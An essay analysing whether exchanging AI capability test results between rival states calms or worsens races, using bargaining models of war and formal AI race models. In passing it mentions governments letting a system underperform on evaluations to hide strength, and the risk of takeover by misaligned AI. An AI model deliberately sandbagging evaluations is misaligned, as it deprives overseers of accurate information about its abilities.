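# Does Transparency About Relative AI Capabilities Calm or Intensify Races Between Rival States?

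## What rivals can know, and what a calmer race means

Transparency about relative AI capabilities means that rival states, or the companies that build AI inside them, know how their systems compare with the other side's. Theorists disagree about whether this knowledge makes a race safer. Political scientists who study bargaining trace some wars to hidden strength that disclosure could have revealed in time to prevent them. In several models of technology races, however, a developer who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety work to stay ahead.

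US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that the United States and China expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models", as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Suppose the two states went further and shared test results as well as methods. Each runs its strongest system on the same hundred tasks, and one scores 70 and the other 64. Before the exchange, the state with 64 had feared that its rival was near 90, and the state with 70 had assumed that its rival was near 40.

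A bargaining theorist expects transparency to calm the race. The weaker state learns that it does not face imminent domination, the stronger one learns that it cannot dictate terms, and both can negotiate from the same estimate. A race modeller expects the same two numbers to intensify the race, because the stronger state learns that its lead is six tasks, not thirty. It now sees that it could lose during the month it had set aside for safety testing. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models this tension formally. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues give the hopeful side of the argument, which is that states will not wrongly believe they are behind and start a dangerous race if they know each other's capabilities.

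Both predictions could be true of the same exchange, because they concern different things a state might learn and different senses in which a race might become calmer.

### What an evaluation measures

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. A tester gives the system tasks, such as repairing faults in a program or breaking into a practice computer network, and scores how well it does them under fixed conditions. The same system may do far better with more attempts, better tools or a tester who knows how to prompt it, so a careful reader treats a score as a minimum estimate of what the system can do.

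Developers run such tests on their own systems during training and before release. Government institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test systems from several companies, often with the companies' cooperation. Independent organisations such as the American non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) do the same. A rival state will care who produced a score, because companies have commercial reasons to inflate their own systems' scores, and a government that wants to hide its strength has reasons to let a system underperform.

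Even an honest score covers only the system that someone submitted. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, build one of their models around the gap between the systems that AI firms have released and the stronger ones they keep in-house. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that existing assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate. If each score in the imagined exchange could be off by five tasks in either direction, scores of 70 and 64 would not show who is ahead.

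### Four things a rival might see

The *leader* is the state or developer ahead in AI capability, the *laggard* is the one behind, and the *capability gap* is the distance between them. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses "leader" and "laggard" this way in a model of states that must decide whether to deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. A laggard's behavior depends partly on whether it thinks it can close the gap. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says the United States has an advantage in AI but China remains close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

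A test score measures **current capability**, what a system can do on the day of the test. A rival would also want to know at least three other things, and a score is a poor guide to all of them.

One thing rivals can know about each other is **safety effort**, meaning how much testing, containment and caution a developer puts into its work. Two developers with identical capability scores may differ completely in safety effort. In the race model of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), each developer chooses at every step whether to follow safety precautions, and one that ignores them faces some probability of exposure. If it is exposed, no one buys its products and it earns nothing. This kind of visibility penalizes carelessness, and can do so without revealing who is ahead.

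A state may also want to know whether its rival has slowed down. Only a series of scores can show this, and only after the fact. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study this kind of visibility by itself. In their model, two firms each decide when to stop developing, and each learns that the other has stopped only after a delay, the *detection lag*. The lag matters because a firm may be willing to stop only if its rival stops too.

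A state may also want to know a rival's **intentions**, meaning what the rival wants, what it would do with a lead, and whether it is racing at all. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine the argument that states should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. One of the argument's four key assumptions is that some other actor is already racing or is likely to. They think certainty that a rival will race might justify racing in return, but they find such certainty implausible. Rendall and his co-authors likewise write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. No capability test could settle whether a rival is racing. A government can announce its intentions, but the other side still has to decide whether to believe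 it. Bessent announced the intentions of two governments when he said, after the November summit in Shenzhen, that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Much of the apparent contradiction in this literature comes from not distinguishing these four. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) concludes that the more teams know about capabilities, the greater the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) concludes nearly the opposite, that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain *pacing*, which means holding capability growth to the speed at which safety work advances. But in the 2013 model each team has a fixed capability and chooses its precautions once, so a team that learns its rival's capability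 learns only how close the rival is. In the 2026 model firms set their speed at every moment, so a firm that watches its rival's capability also learns whether the rival is holding back, and can respond before the rival has built a large lead.

This clarifies the theory but leaves a practical problem. Two governments that exchanged scores every few months would learn both how close the race was and whether the other side was showing restraint, and they could not choose to receive only the reassuring information.

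### Who knows what, and how the models predict

Armstrong and his co-authors compare three conditions. Under *no information*, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Under *private information*, each team knows only its own capability. Under *public information*, every team knows every team's capability. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager apply the same three conditions to states.

Armstrong and colleagues defend the odd-sounding no-information condition in a footnote. They argue that organisations know what resources they have, but not how hard AI is or which routes lead to it, so they are in effect ignorant of their own ability to build it. That was a fair description in 2013, but it fits less well now that developers test their systems constantly. Two states that keep their test results secret are roughly in the private condition, and exchanging results would move them towards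 the public one. The useful comparison for policy is therefore between private and public information. Here the results of the 2013 model are mixed, and depend on how hostile the teams are and how much capability matters.

The predictions in these models are Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice, though the result may still be bad for all of them.

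Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a small example to set out the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind. If neither state races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A state therefore does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). The only equilibrium is for both to race, although both would prefer that neither did. Under these payoffs, learning a rival's intentions would not change a state's best choice.

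The two philosophers reject that picture. Suppose that racing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4, because a disaster would ruin the racer too. A state then prefers to hold back if its rival does, but still prefers to race if its rival races. There are two equilibria, and a state's best choice depends entirely on what it expects its rival to do. *Racing to Ruin* describes the same switch for firms. When the risk of disaster is high relative to the profit from going further, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. Whether transparency about slowdowns and intentions has any value therefore depends on how bad a lone racer's prospects are, which is disputed.

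When capabilities are private, the models need a refinement called a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which a player who does not know its rival's capability chooses the best reply on average across all the capabilities the rival might have. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong and colleagues used this version for their private case. In either version, the players correctly anticipate each other's strategies and know how much the others mind losing. The models thus vary what rivals know about capability but assume that they understand one another's motives rather well, better than Washington and Beijing do.

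### Three meanings of "calmer"

A calmer race could mean that war or sabotage is less likely, that development is slower, or that developers take more care over safety. People who ask whether transparency calms a race often have only one of these in mind.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat preventive war and a takeover by misaligned AI (AI with goals at odds with human values) as separate risks that rest on different assumptions. A state has a motive for preventive war if it believes that AGI would let a rival dominate it, even if that belief is false. A takeover requires a misaligned system, and it could happen even if states are on excellent terms. Reducing one risk may therefore not reduce the other.

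Developers can also slow down without taking more care. A developer that runs short of chips may slow down and skip its tests to make up the time. The effect of a slowdown also depends on where the danger comes from, and the two Fudenberg and Koh papers make different assumptions about this. In *Racing to Ruin*, the risk comes from pushing the technology forward, so stopping ends any new risk at once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it comes from capabilities being ahead of safety, so the danger persists through a pause until safety work has caught up.

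In the imagined exchange, the scores of 70 and 64 probably make the trailing state less likely to act aggressively, since it had expected to be much further behind. They probably also make both sides hurry and take less care. Even the first effect is uncertain, because a leader that finds its lead smaller than it thought may be tempted to sabotage its rival before the rival overtakes it.

Suppose instead that the scores are 90 and 40, and that both sides had expected to be level. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability, so the leader has room to be careful. But the laggard now has proof that it is losing, and it may consider a *preventive attack*, one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such a war especially plausible if the leader cannot credibly promise not to use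 AGI to dominate. Exchanging honest scores does not make that promise credible. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also puts more weight on this inability to make binding promises than on hidden information.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models are useful for showing which assumption produces a result, as the change from 4 to 2.5 did above, but they can't establish which numbers describe actual governments. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms, and say only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

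Laboratory experiments test whether people behave as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe actions over at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Unsafe actions earned more immediately and moved a player ahead faster, but they raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The setback affected only that player, whereas the disaster in most race models affects everyone. Such experiments can show how people react to being behind, but they are much weaker evidence of how a national security council would react.

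Historical cases involve real states with a great deal to lose, and in some of them satellites or spies revealed what a rival had. But there are few such cases, and analysts could count missiles in a photograph, whereas Rendall and his co-authors think AI capabilities can't be counted that way. The conduct of AI developers and governments since 2025 involves the right technology and actors, but chip controls, investment and domestic politics were all changing at the same time, and a company that wants to move faster will find it convenient to point to a rival whatever the published scores are.

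## Bargaining models of war

The hope that shared test scores would calm a race rests on a theory of why states fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon starts from the fact that both sides lose lives and money in a war, which they could have saved by agreeing on the same outcome beforehand. An explanation of a war must therefore show why the leaders failed to find a deal that both would have preferred, as well as why each side expected to gain from fighting.

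### The bargaining range

Fearon imagines two states dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of taking the whole sum. On average, fighting is worth $30 to each state (half of $100, less the $20). Any split that gives each state more than $30 is better for both than fighting, and these splits make up the *bargaining range*.

If states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and A would win a war with probability *p*, then fighting is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B, where *a* and *b* are each state's costs of war. Both prefer peace if A's share of the prize is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The width of this bargaining range is *a* + *b*, the combined cost of the war. Fearon measures these costs relative to what a state hopes to win. A government that believes AI will decide who dominates the next century would therefore see the costs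 of even a destructive war as fairly small, so the range would be narrow.

The result assumes that leaders are not risk-seeking and that they can divide the prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that the prize can be divided in technology races. They argue that the winner's reward may be so large and sudden that it makes little sense to think of the states as bargaining over shares of it.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that states fight over an indivisible prize because they cannot commit to a peaceful way of allocating it. Two states could draw lots with the same odds that a war would give them and avoid the losses from fighting, but the loser would refuse to abide by the draw. By the same reasoning, rivals racing for a winner-takes-all technology could agree in advance that whoever gets there first will share the benefits, but the laggard would have no way to hold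 the winner to the agreement.

### What hidden strength does

States can fail to settle within the bargaining range if they disagree about their odds of winning. If each state in the $100 example feels certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would reach the same estimate, so a disagreement between them must come from private information, such as one side's knowledge of how good its troops are. Both sides would gain by sharing what they know, so a complete explanation of war must also include why they don't.

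In a simple example of bargaining with hidden strength, one state, the proposer, offers another, the responder, a share of a prize worth 1. The responder either accepts or goes to war, which costs each side 0.1. Only the responder knows whether it is weak or strong. It wins a war with probability 0.3 if weak and 0.6 if strong. After subtracting the cost, war is worth 0.2 to a weak responder and 0.5 to a strong one, so each accepts any offer at least that large.

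| | Responder is weak | Responder is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer offers 0.2 | Responder accepts; proposer keeps 0.8 | War; proposer expects 0.3 |
| Proposer offers 0.5 | Responder accepts; proposer keeps 0.5 | Responder accepts; proposer keeps 0.5 |

The low offer earns the proposer 0.3 more than the high one if the responder is weak, and 0.2 less if it is strong. The low offer therefore has the higher expected payoff whenever the proposer puts the chance of weakness above 0.4. Suppose the proposer correctly puts it at 0.7. It offers 0.2, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.65 instead of a certain 0.5 and leads to war 30% of the time. The proposer has made no mistake and knowingly risks war to get a better deal.

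If a trustworthy test reveals the responder's strength before the proposer makes its offer, the proposer offers 0.2 to a weak responder and 0.5 to a strong one. Both accept, so there is no war. The proposer's expected share rises from 0.65 to 0.71. The responder gains nothing, because a weak one still gets 0.2 and a strong one gets the 0.5 it would have expected from fighting. The proposer gets everything saved by avoiding war because it makes the only offer. A responder with some bargaining power would get part of it.

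The test has a different effect if the proposer initially thinks there is only a 0.3 chance that the responder is weak. Without the test, the proposer would have offered 0.5 to be safe, and there would have been no war. With the test, a weak responder's share falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Transparency prevents no war in this case, but it removes the protection that a weak state had from its rival's doubt, so a weak state would refuse the test if it could.

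In the imagined exchange of scores, the state that scored 64 gains bargaining power because its rival had underestimated it. The state that scored 70 loses some, even though it is ahead, because its rival had overestimated it.

A responder without a test cannot convince the proposer that it is strong by announcing it, because a weak responder would make the same announcement if doing so brought an offer of 0.5. Fearon proves more generally that if announcements do not themselves change either side's payoffs, and the proposer does not choose its demands at random, the proposer makes the same demand whatever it hears. Announcements therefore do not change the risk of war.

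An announcement persuades only if a weak or half-hearted state would find it too burdensome to copy. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliances. He warns that such signals can make war more likely, since mobilisation convinces a rival partly by creating a danger that only a determined state would accept. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, is more optimistic about signalling strength, and writes that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to reveal their capabilities credibly without much sacrifice. If he is right, states whose strength stays hidden are often hiding it deliberately.

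Even an imprecise test could help, because the war in the example depends on how far apart the two possible strengths are. Suppose that an evaluation leaves the proposer unsure whether the responder is weak or strong, but shows that its chance of winning is either 0.3 or 0.35. The proposer can then guarantee peace by offering 0.25 instead of 0.2, and with a belief of 0.7 it does so. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) has a similar result in a model of a government that divides resources with an opposing group of uncertain military power. The government chooses a division that guarantees peace when its uncertainty is low, and risks war when it is high.

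Capability tests cannot show how much a state minds fighting. Suppose both sides agree that the responder would win a war with probability 0.6, but only the responder knows whether war would cost it 0.1 or 0.4. The smallest share it will accept is again either 0.5 or 0.2, so the proposer faces the same choice as in the table. If the proposer believes there is a 0.7 probability that the responder will accept 0.2, war again follows 30% of the time, even though the two sides agree about their relative power. Fearon uses a case of this kind to correct the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who held that states rarely fight if they agree about their relative strength.

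The historical evidence for hidden strength is also weaker than the evidence for hidden resolve, as Fearon admits. If hidden strength often mattered, leaders facing a stubborn opponent would sometimes conclude that the opponent must be stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis, though leaders very often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. He suggests that disagreements about power may come more from the difficulty of judging complicated military questions than from secrets. Disclosure would do less to settle such disagreements, because two general staffs can draw different conclusions from the same scores. *War Is in the Error Term* also argues that researchers cannot tell which crises will end in war just by finding uncertainty in them, because states that face uncertainty sometimes fight and sometimes stay at peace.

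### Why states hide what they have

Fearon's main example of a disagreement about strength is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Those two estimates add up to more than 100 percent, and the confident Russians rejected repeated Japanese offers to compromise over Korea and Manchuria.

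Japan had excellent intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved over the previous decade, but it could not use that knowledge to get a better deal. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about Japanese troops, and Japan would have reduced its chances of winning by explaining its war plans.

Japan's secrets were partly a by-product of its reforms. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) show that states can also create such secrets deliberately. The states in their models start with no private information and decide how much to invest in arms before they bargain. Across a large class of these models, states have incentives to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

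The offer example shows one way this can happen. Suppose the responder starts out weak but can become strong by secretly spending 0.1. If the proposer were sure that the responder had not armed, it would offer 0.2, and the responder would do better to arm, which would leave it with 0.4 (0.5 less the 0.1 spent). If the proposer were sure that the responder had armed, it would offer 0.5, and the responder would do better not to arm. The proposer therefore cannot be sure either way in equilibrium. The responder arms 60% of the time, the proposer offers 0.2 a third of the time, and war breaks out 20% of the time.

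If the proposer could see the responder arm, there would be no war. But the responder would then arm every time, more often than when arming is hidden, because openly spending 0.1 would raise its share from 0.2 to 0.5.

*Strategic Ambiguity* models weak states that may or may not own advanced weapons. Such a state can sometimes deter an attack by leaving its rivals in doubt, which can substitute for a costly weapons programme. Under the conditions the model focuses on, letting weak states keep their secrets can reduce the threat of proliferation and make both strong and weak states better off, contrary to the usual argument for arms inspections. A state that lags in AI might respond in the same way. It has less reason to hurry while its rival overestimates it, and a published score that exposes its weakness gives it a reason to catch up.

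Some capabilities also lose their value once a rival learns about them. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* examines secret military capabilities in long peacetime competitions, where a state can reveal a capability to gain political advantage or conceal it to keep it useful in war. Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it could be duplicated and if they doubt that the adversary can counter it.

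AI capabilities differ greatly in how easily a rival can counter them once it knows about them. A system that has found an unknown flaw in a rival's network loses its advantage as soon as the rival learns of the flaw and repairs it. A high score for general programming gives the rival nothing to repair, so a government might be happy to advertise it. If governments behave as Green and Long expect, the results they volunteer will reveal least about the capabilities their rivals most fear.

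In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020), a maritime strategist at the US Naval War College, objects that a state need not choose between concealing and revealing a capability. A navy can convince its rivals that it can hit ships from a given distance while keeping the missile's technical details secret. Holmes adds that outward signs of strength can mislead. Soviet warships looked invincible because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while American ships, which stored missiles inside the hull, looked unimpressive but were much better. A score on a shared AI test would be harder to fake than such outward signs, if each side could be sure how the other had run the test.

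### When disclosure reveals a coming shift in power

Verified strength brings peace in the offer example partly because strength there stays fixed. Fearon's second explanation for war involves a shift in strength and no secrets. If one state is about to become much stronger, its declining rival would like a promise that it will not exploit its new strength. The rising state would like to give that promise to avoid being attacked while it is still weak. But nobody can enforce the promise, and once the rising state is stronger, it will do better by demanding more. The declining state may therefore fight while its odds are good. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it expects no invasion.

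Powell works out how large a shift in power must be to cause war. Suppose two states divide a prize every year, and a war settles the division for good but destroys a fifth of the prize's value. The declining state would win today with probability 0.6, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the prize each year. Next year its chance of winning will fall to 0.3. The rising state could then get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 by fighting and will accept no less, which leaves the declining state 0.44, so it does better to attack now.

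If the declining state's chance of winning were going to fall only to 0.4, the rising state would settle for 0.48 of the prize, the declining state would keep 0.52, and peace would hold. More generally, if states are patient enough that one year's share hardly matters, a preventive attack is worthwhile when the fall in the declining state's chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the prize that survives a war, exceeds the fraction that the war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a fall of more than 0.25 is enough.

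This calculation assumes that both states know power is shifting. A state that does not know it is declining has no such reason to attack, and disclosure can give it one. A single exchange of 70 and 64 would not reveal a shift in power, but if repeated exchanges showed the laggard gaining ten tasks every quarter, the leader could estimate when it would lose its lead.

Powell also describes a case in which learning more about a rival made war more likely. During the 1930s, Britain and France made growing concessions to Germany in the hope of satisfying Hitler, whose aims they did not know. After Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became more confident that they understood him and concluded that they were unwilling to give him what he wanted. Powell finds Germany's all-out air offensive and invasion plans in the summer of 1940 hard to reconcile with the alternative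 explanation that Germany fought because it doubted British resolve. Britain learned more about Germany's intentions than its weapons, so the case is a better guide to what might happen if a state discovered its rival's plans for advanced AI than to the effect of a test score.

Governments usually have imperfect intelligence about a rival's progress. As Emery-Xu and colleagues report, Bas and Coe (2016) modelled a strong state that receives noisy signals about a weaker state's efforts to acquire new arms. The strong state's estimate of how long the weaker state needs to finish predicts preventive war better than whether the weaker state is arming. If the same holds for AI, a government would worry more about learning that its rival is six months from a decisive system than that its rival trains large ones. Capability evaluations directly inform estimates of the time remaining, and could lengthen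 or shorten them.

One remedy Fearon mentions is for a rising state to limit or give away some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they gained territory and let their rivals make compensating gains. An AI leader might cap its computing power or give the laggard access to its systems, and the laggard would have to be able to see that it had done so. But access to advanced AI is itself a source of power. Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands in 1939 largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and an AI leader might refuse to share its systems for the same reason.

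### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A government that fears a rival's AI project could try to deter it by threatening a preventive attack, such as disabling data centres or corrupting software. Whether this works depends on how well the government can see what its rival is doing.

Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *Known Unknowns*, separate two sources of rapid shifts in power. Some shifts come from economic growth and can cause preventive war, although Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, notes that such shifts are rare. Most come from a decision to invest in arms. If rivals can see that decision perfectly, there is peace, because a state that expects to be attacked for investing does not invest. If they cannot see it, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the arms only once it has them. Its rivals know this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that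 it is arming.

In their formal appendix, Debs and Monteiro give the deterring state an imperfect signal of whether its rival has invested. The rival never invests under some conditions, but under others it sometimes does, and the deterring state then attacks whenever it detects investment and sometimes when it doesn't. Better visibility would therefore deter states that want to arm and also protect those that are not arming.

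In Powell's model, a declining state attacks because it can see the future clearly, whereas Debs and Monteiro find that such clarity keeps the peace. The results differ because only in Debs and Monteiro's model can the rising state choose to stay weak. AI development has features of both cases. A government can cancel a military programme, and a single enormous training run is something like one. But much AI progress comes from companies competing for customers, so a state that wanted to prove it was not rising would have to halt part of its own economy. The more AI progress resembles ordinary economic growth, the less a threat of sabotage can deter it, and the more likely it is that disclosure will only help a worried rival decide when to strike.

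Sabotage is also much less destructive than war, which makes the threat more believable and the temptation greater. In Powell's formula, an attack that destroyed only a twentieth of the prize would be worthwhile after a fall of little more than 0.05 in the chance of winning. That figure overstates the danger, because the formula assumes that fighting settles matters permanently. A state can rebuild a data centre, so a saboteur gains only time and might have to strike repeatedly, risking retaliation each time.

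The threat of sabotage also reduces the visibility it depends on. If a high score makes sabotage more likely, a state nearing a dangerous capability has a strong motive to withhold its best system from testing, let it underperform, or move the work out of its rival's sight. The rival must then act on weaker evidence, and Debs and Monteiro find that states in that situation sometimes attack after detecting nothing.

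### Monitoring that exposes what it measures

Inspections thorough enough to settle a rival's doubts might also show it how to attack. Fearon's analysis of first strikes can be used to quantify this danger. Suppose two states are evenly matched and war costs each of them 0.1, so the bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Each state lets the other's inspectors into its data centres to confirm that its scores are honest, and the inspectors learn how the buildings are powered and how well they are guarded.

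If this knowledge gives the side that attacks first a 0.55 chance of winning, each state will keep the peace only for a share above 0.45, and the range of peaceful divisions shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.55. If it gives the attacker a 0.65 chance, each state needs more than 0.55, and no division can satisfy both. Peace breaks down once a state's chance of winning is higher when it strikes first than when it is attacked by more than the combined cost of war, which is 0.2 here.

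Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have started many wars by themselves. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, he finds no evidence that they thought war inevitable for that reason alone. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and make other disputes harder to settle. If so, inspections that expose a state's weak points would do the most harm between rivals that already have a serious dispute.

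The risk depends on what an inspector has to see. Scores alone expose very little, but a rival would also want proof that the developer had not withheld or restrained its best system. That proof could require access to training records, computing facilities, and perhaps the system itself, which the rival could copy or search for weaknesses.

Holmes's advice to show the ability and hide the technical details would work if both states trusted a third party to run the tests and report only the results. Without one, the leader has more to lose from an inspection than the laggard does, because the laggard can learn from what it sees. A leader might refuse access only to protect its methods, and the laggard could not tell that refusal from an attempt to hide a much larger lead.

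## Race models with hidden and visible capabilities

In the standard race models, the danger is that a developer in a hurry skips precautions and builds a system that accidentally causes a disaster for everyone, including the developer. The models don't include attacks between rivals.

### Capability minus caution

Armstrong and colleagues (technical report 2013, journal article 2016) model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a *safety level* *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and only the winner builds the system, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

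A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Capability and safety share a scale in this model, where a capability gap of 1 is the ground a team loses by taking full precautions. If full precautions would delay a developer by a year, a gap of 0.1 is a lead of about five weeks. Test scores can't be used in the model without this conversion, because a lead of six tasks in a hundred might equal a week of safety work or a year of it.

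A larger μ makes capability matter more compared with corner-cutting. If μ is 0.5, no lead is large enough for a team to take full precautions and still finish ahead of a rival that takes none. If μ is 4, more than half of leaders could do so.

### What each team does with what it knows

Suppose neither of two teams knows its own capability or its rival's. They are in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety level *s* and each wins half the time. If one team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* and losing (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so the better odds raise its expected payoff by *es*ε/μ. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, its system is now slightly more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. These effects cancel when *s* = μ/(2*e*). If that number is above 1, both teams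 take full precautions.

A team that knows only its own capability can adjust its safety to it. The more capable team still has the higher score in equilibrium, so a team with capability *c* wins with probability *c*/μ. The added risk of disaster from cutting safety by ε therefore lowers its expected payoff by ε*c*/μ. The gain depends on how close together the rival's possible scores are. If safety rises with capability at a rate *k*, scores rise at only 1 − *k*, so cutting safety by ε takes the team past rivals up to ε/(1 − *k*) more capable. This raises its chance of winning by ε/(μ(1 − *k*)), and the difference in payoff between winning and losing is again *es*. With *s* = *kc*, the gain equals the loss when *k* = 1/(1 + *e*). The team therefore chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1, so less capable teams take more risk.

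When both teams can see both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. The leader wants the highest safety level that won't tempt the laggard to overtake. If the leader chooses *s*, the laggard can match its score by choosing *s* minus the gap, and can win by choosing slightly less. For the laggard, winning this way is worth about *s* minus the gap and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so it prefers to lose as long as *es* is no larger than the gap. The leader therefore sets its safety to the gap divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

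At maximum enmity, the leader spends exactly the length of its lead on safety. A developer five weeks ahead spends five weeks on precautions, even if it believes it needs a year. At an enmity of 0.5, it can spend twice its lead, because the laggard would rather see the leader succeed than win with a dangerous system of its own.

The chance of a disaster before anyone knows how capable the teams are is the average of the winner's risk over every possible pair of capabilities. For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues simplify to these:

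| What the teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk of disaster at low μ | Risk of disaster at higher μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(2*e*) | 1 − μ/(2*e*), if μ < 2*e* | 0 |
| Their own capability | *c*/(1 + *e*) | 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + *e*)), if μ < 1 + *e* | (1 + *e*)²/(3μ²) |
| Both capabilities | gap/*e* | 1 − μ/(3*e*), if μ < *e* | *e*/μ − *e*²/(3μ²) |

A few values show how the order changes.

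| Enmity *e* | Capability range μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The no-information condition is the safest in every row, as it always is in this model. Most of the increase in risk in the first two rows comes from teams learning their own strength. Moving from private to public information, which is the step relevant to an exchange of scores, adds 0 to 15 percentage points of risk at maximum enmity and removes 11 points in the last row.

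### Why seeing a rival can help or hurt

When μ is 2 and enmity is 1, a state with a capability of 1.8 chooses a safety level of 0.9 if it knows only its own capability. If it can see that its rival is at 1.7, it has a lead of 0.1 and chooses a safety level of 0.1, so the chance of a disaster is 90%. If it sees a rival at 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 1 and there is no risk.

Seeing the rival's capability makes this leader more careful about half the time, because half of the weaker rivals it could face are at least 0.9 behind it. But this information can raise the leader's safety only from 0.9 to 1, and can lower it almost to 0. Averaged over all these rivals, the risk is 28% with public information and 10% with private information.

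At maximum enmity, public information does no harm on average when the leading state is weak. A state with a capability of 0.6 that knows only its own strength chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it can also see its rival's capability, its safety level depends on the gap between them, but the average over weaker rivals is still 0.3. Public information does a great deal of harm when the leader is strong, which is why the two columns of the table are equal in the first row and differ after that.

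When capabilities are private, a disaster requires a weak winner, which means both states must be weak. A disaster under public capabilities requires only that the two states be close, which can happen at any level of strength. As the range of possible capabilities, μ, grows, the chance that both states are weak falls in proportion to 1/μ², while the chance that they are close falls only in proportion to 1/μ. Quadrupling the range therefore cuts the risk by a factor of about 16 with private information and about 4 with public information.

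Lower enmity improves safety much more when capabilities are public. Cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety of a leader that can see its rival, up to the maximum of 1, because the gap is divided by a number half as large. The same cut raises the safety of a state that sees only itself by a third, since 1 + *e* falls from 2 to 1.5. Public information is therefore safer than private information in the last row of the table. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share more when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keep their knowledge private otherwise. They add that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement would need.

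For μ of at least *e* + 1, the formulas make public information the riskier condition exactly when μ is greater than ((*e* + 1)² + *e*²)/(3*e*). At an enmity of 0.5, that threshold is 1.67. The version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' article that the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* put online in November 2023 has (*e* + 1)³ instead of (*e* + 1)². The cube appears to be a misprint. At maximum enmity, it would make public information riskier only if μ is above 3, but at μ = 2 the risk is already 42% with public information and 33% without it.

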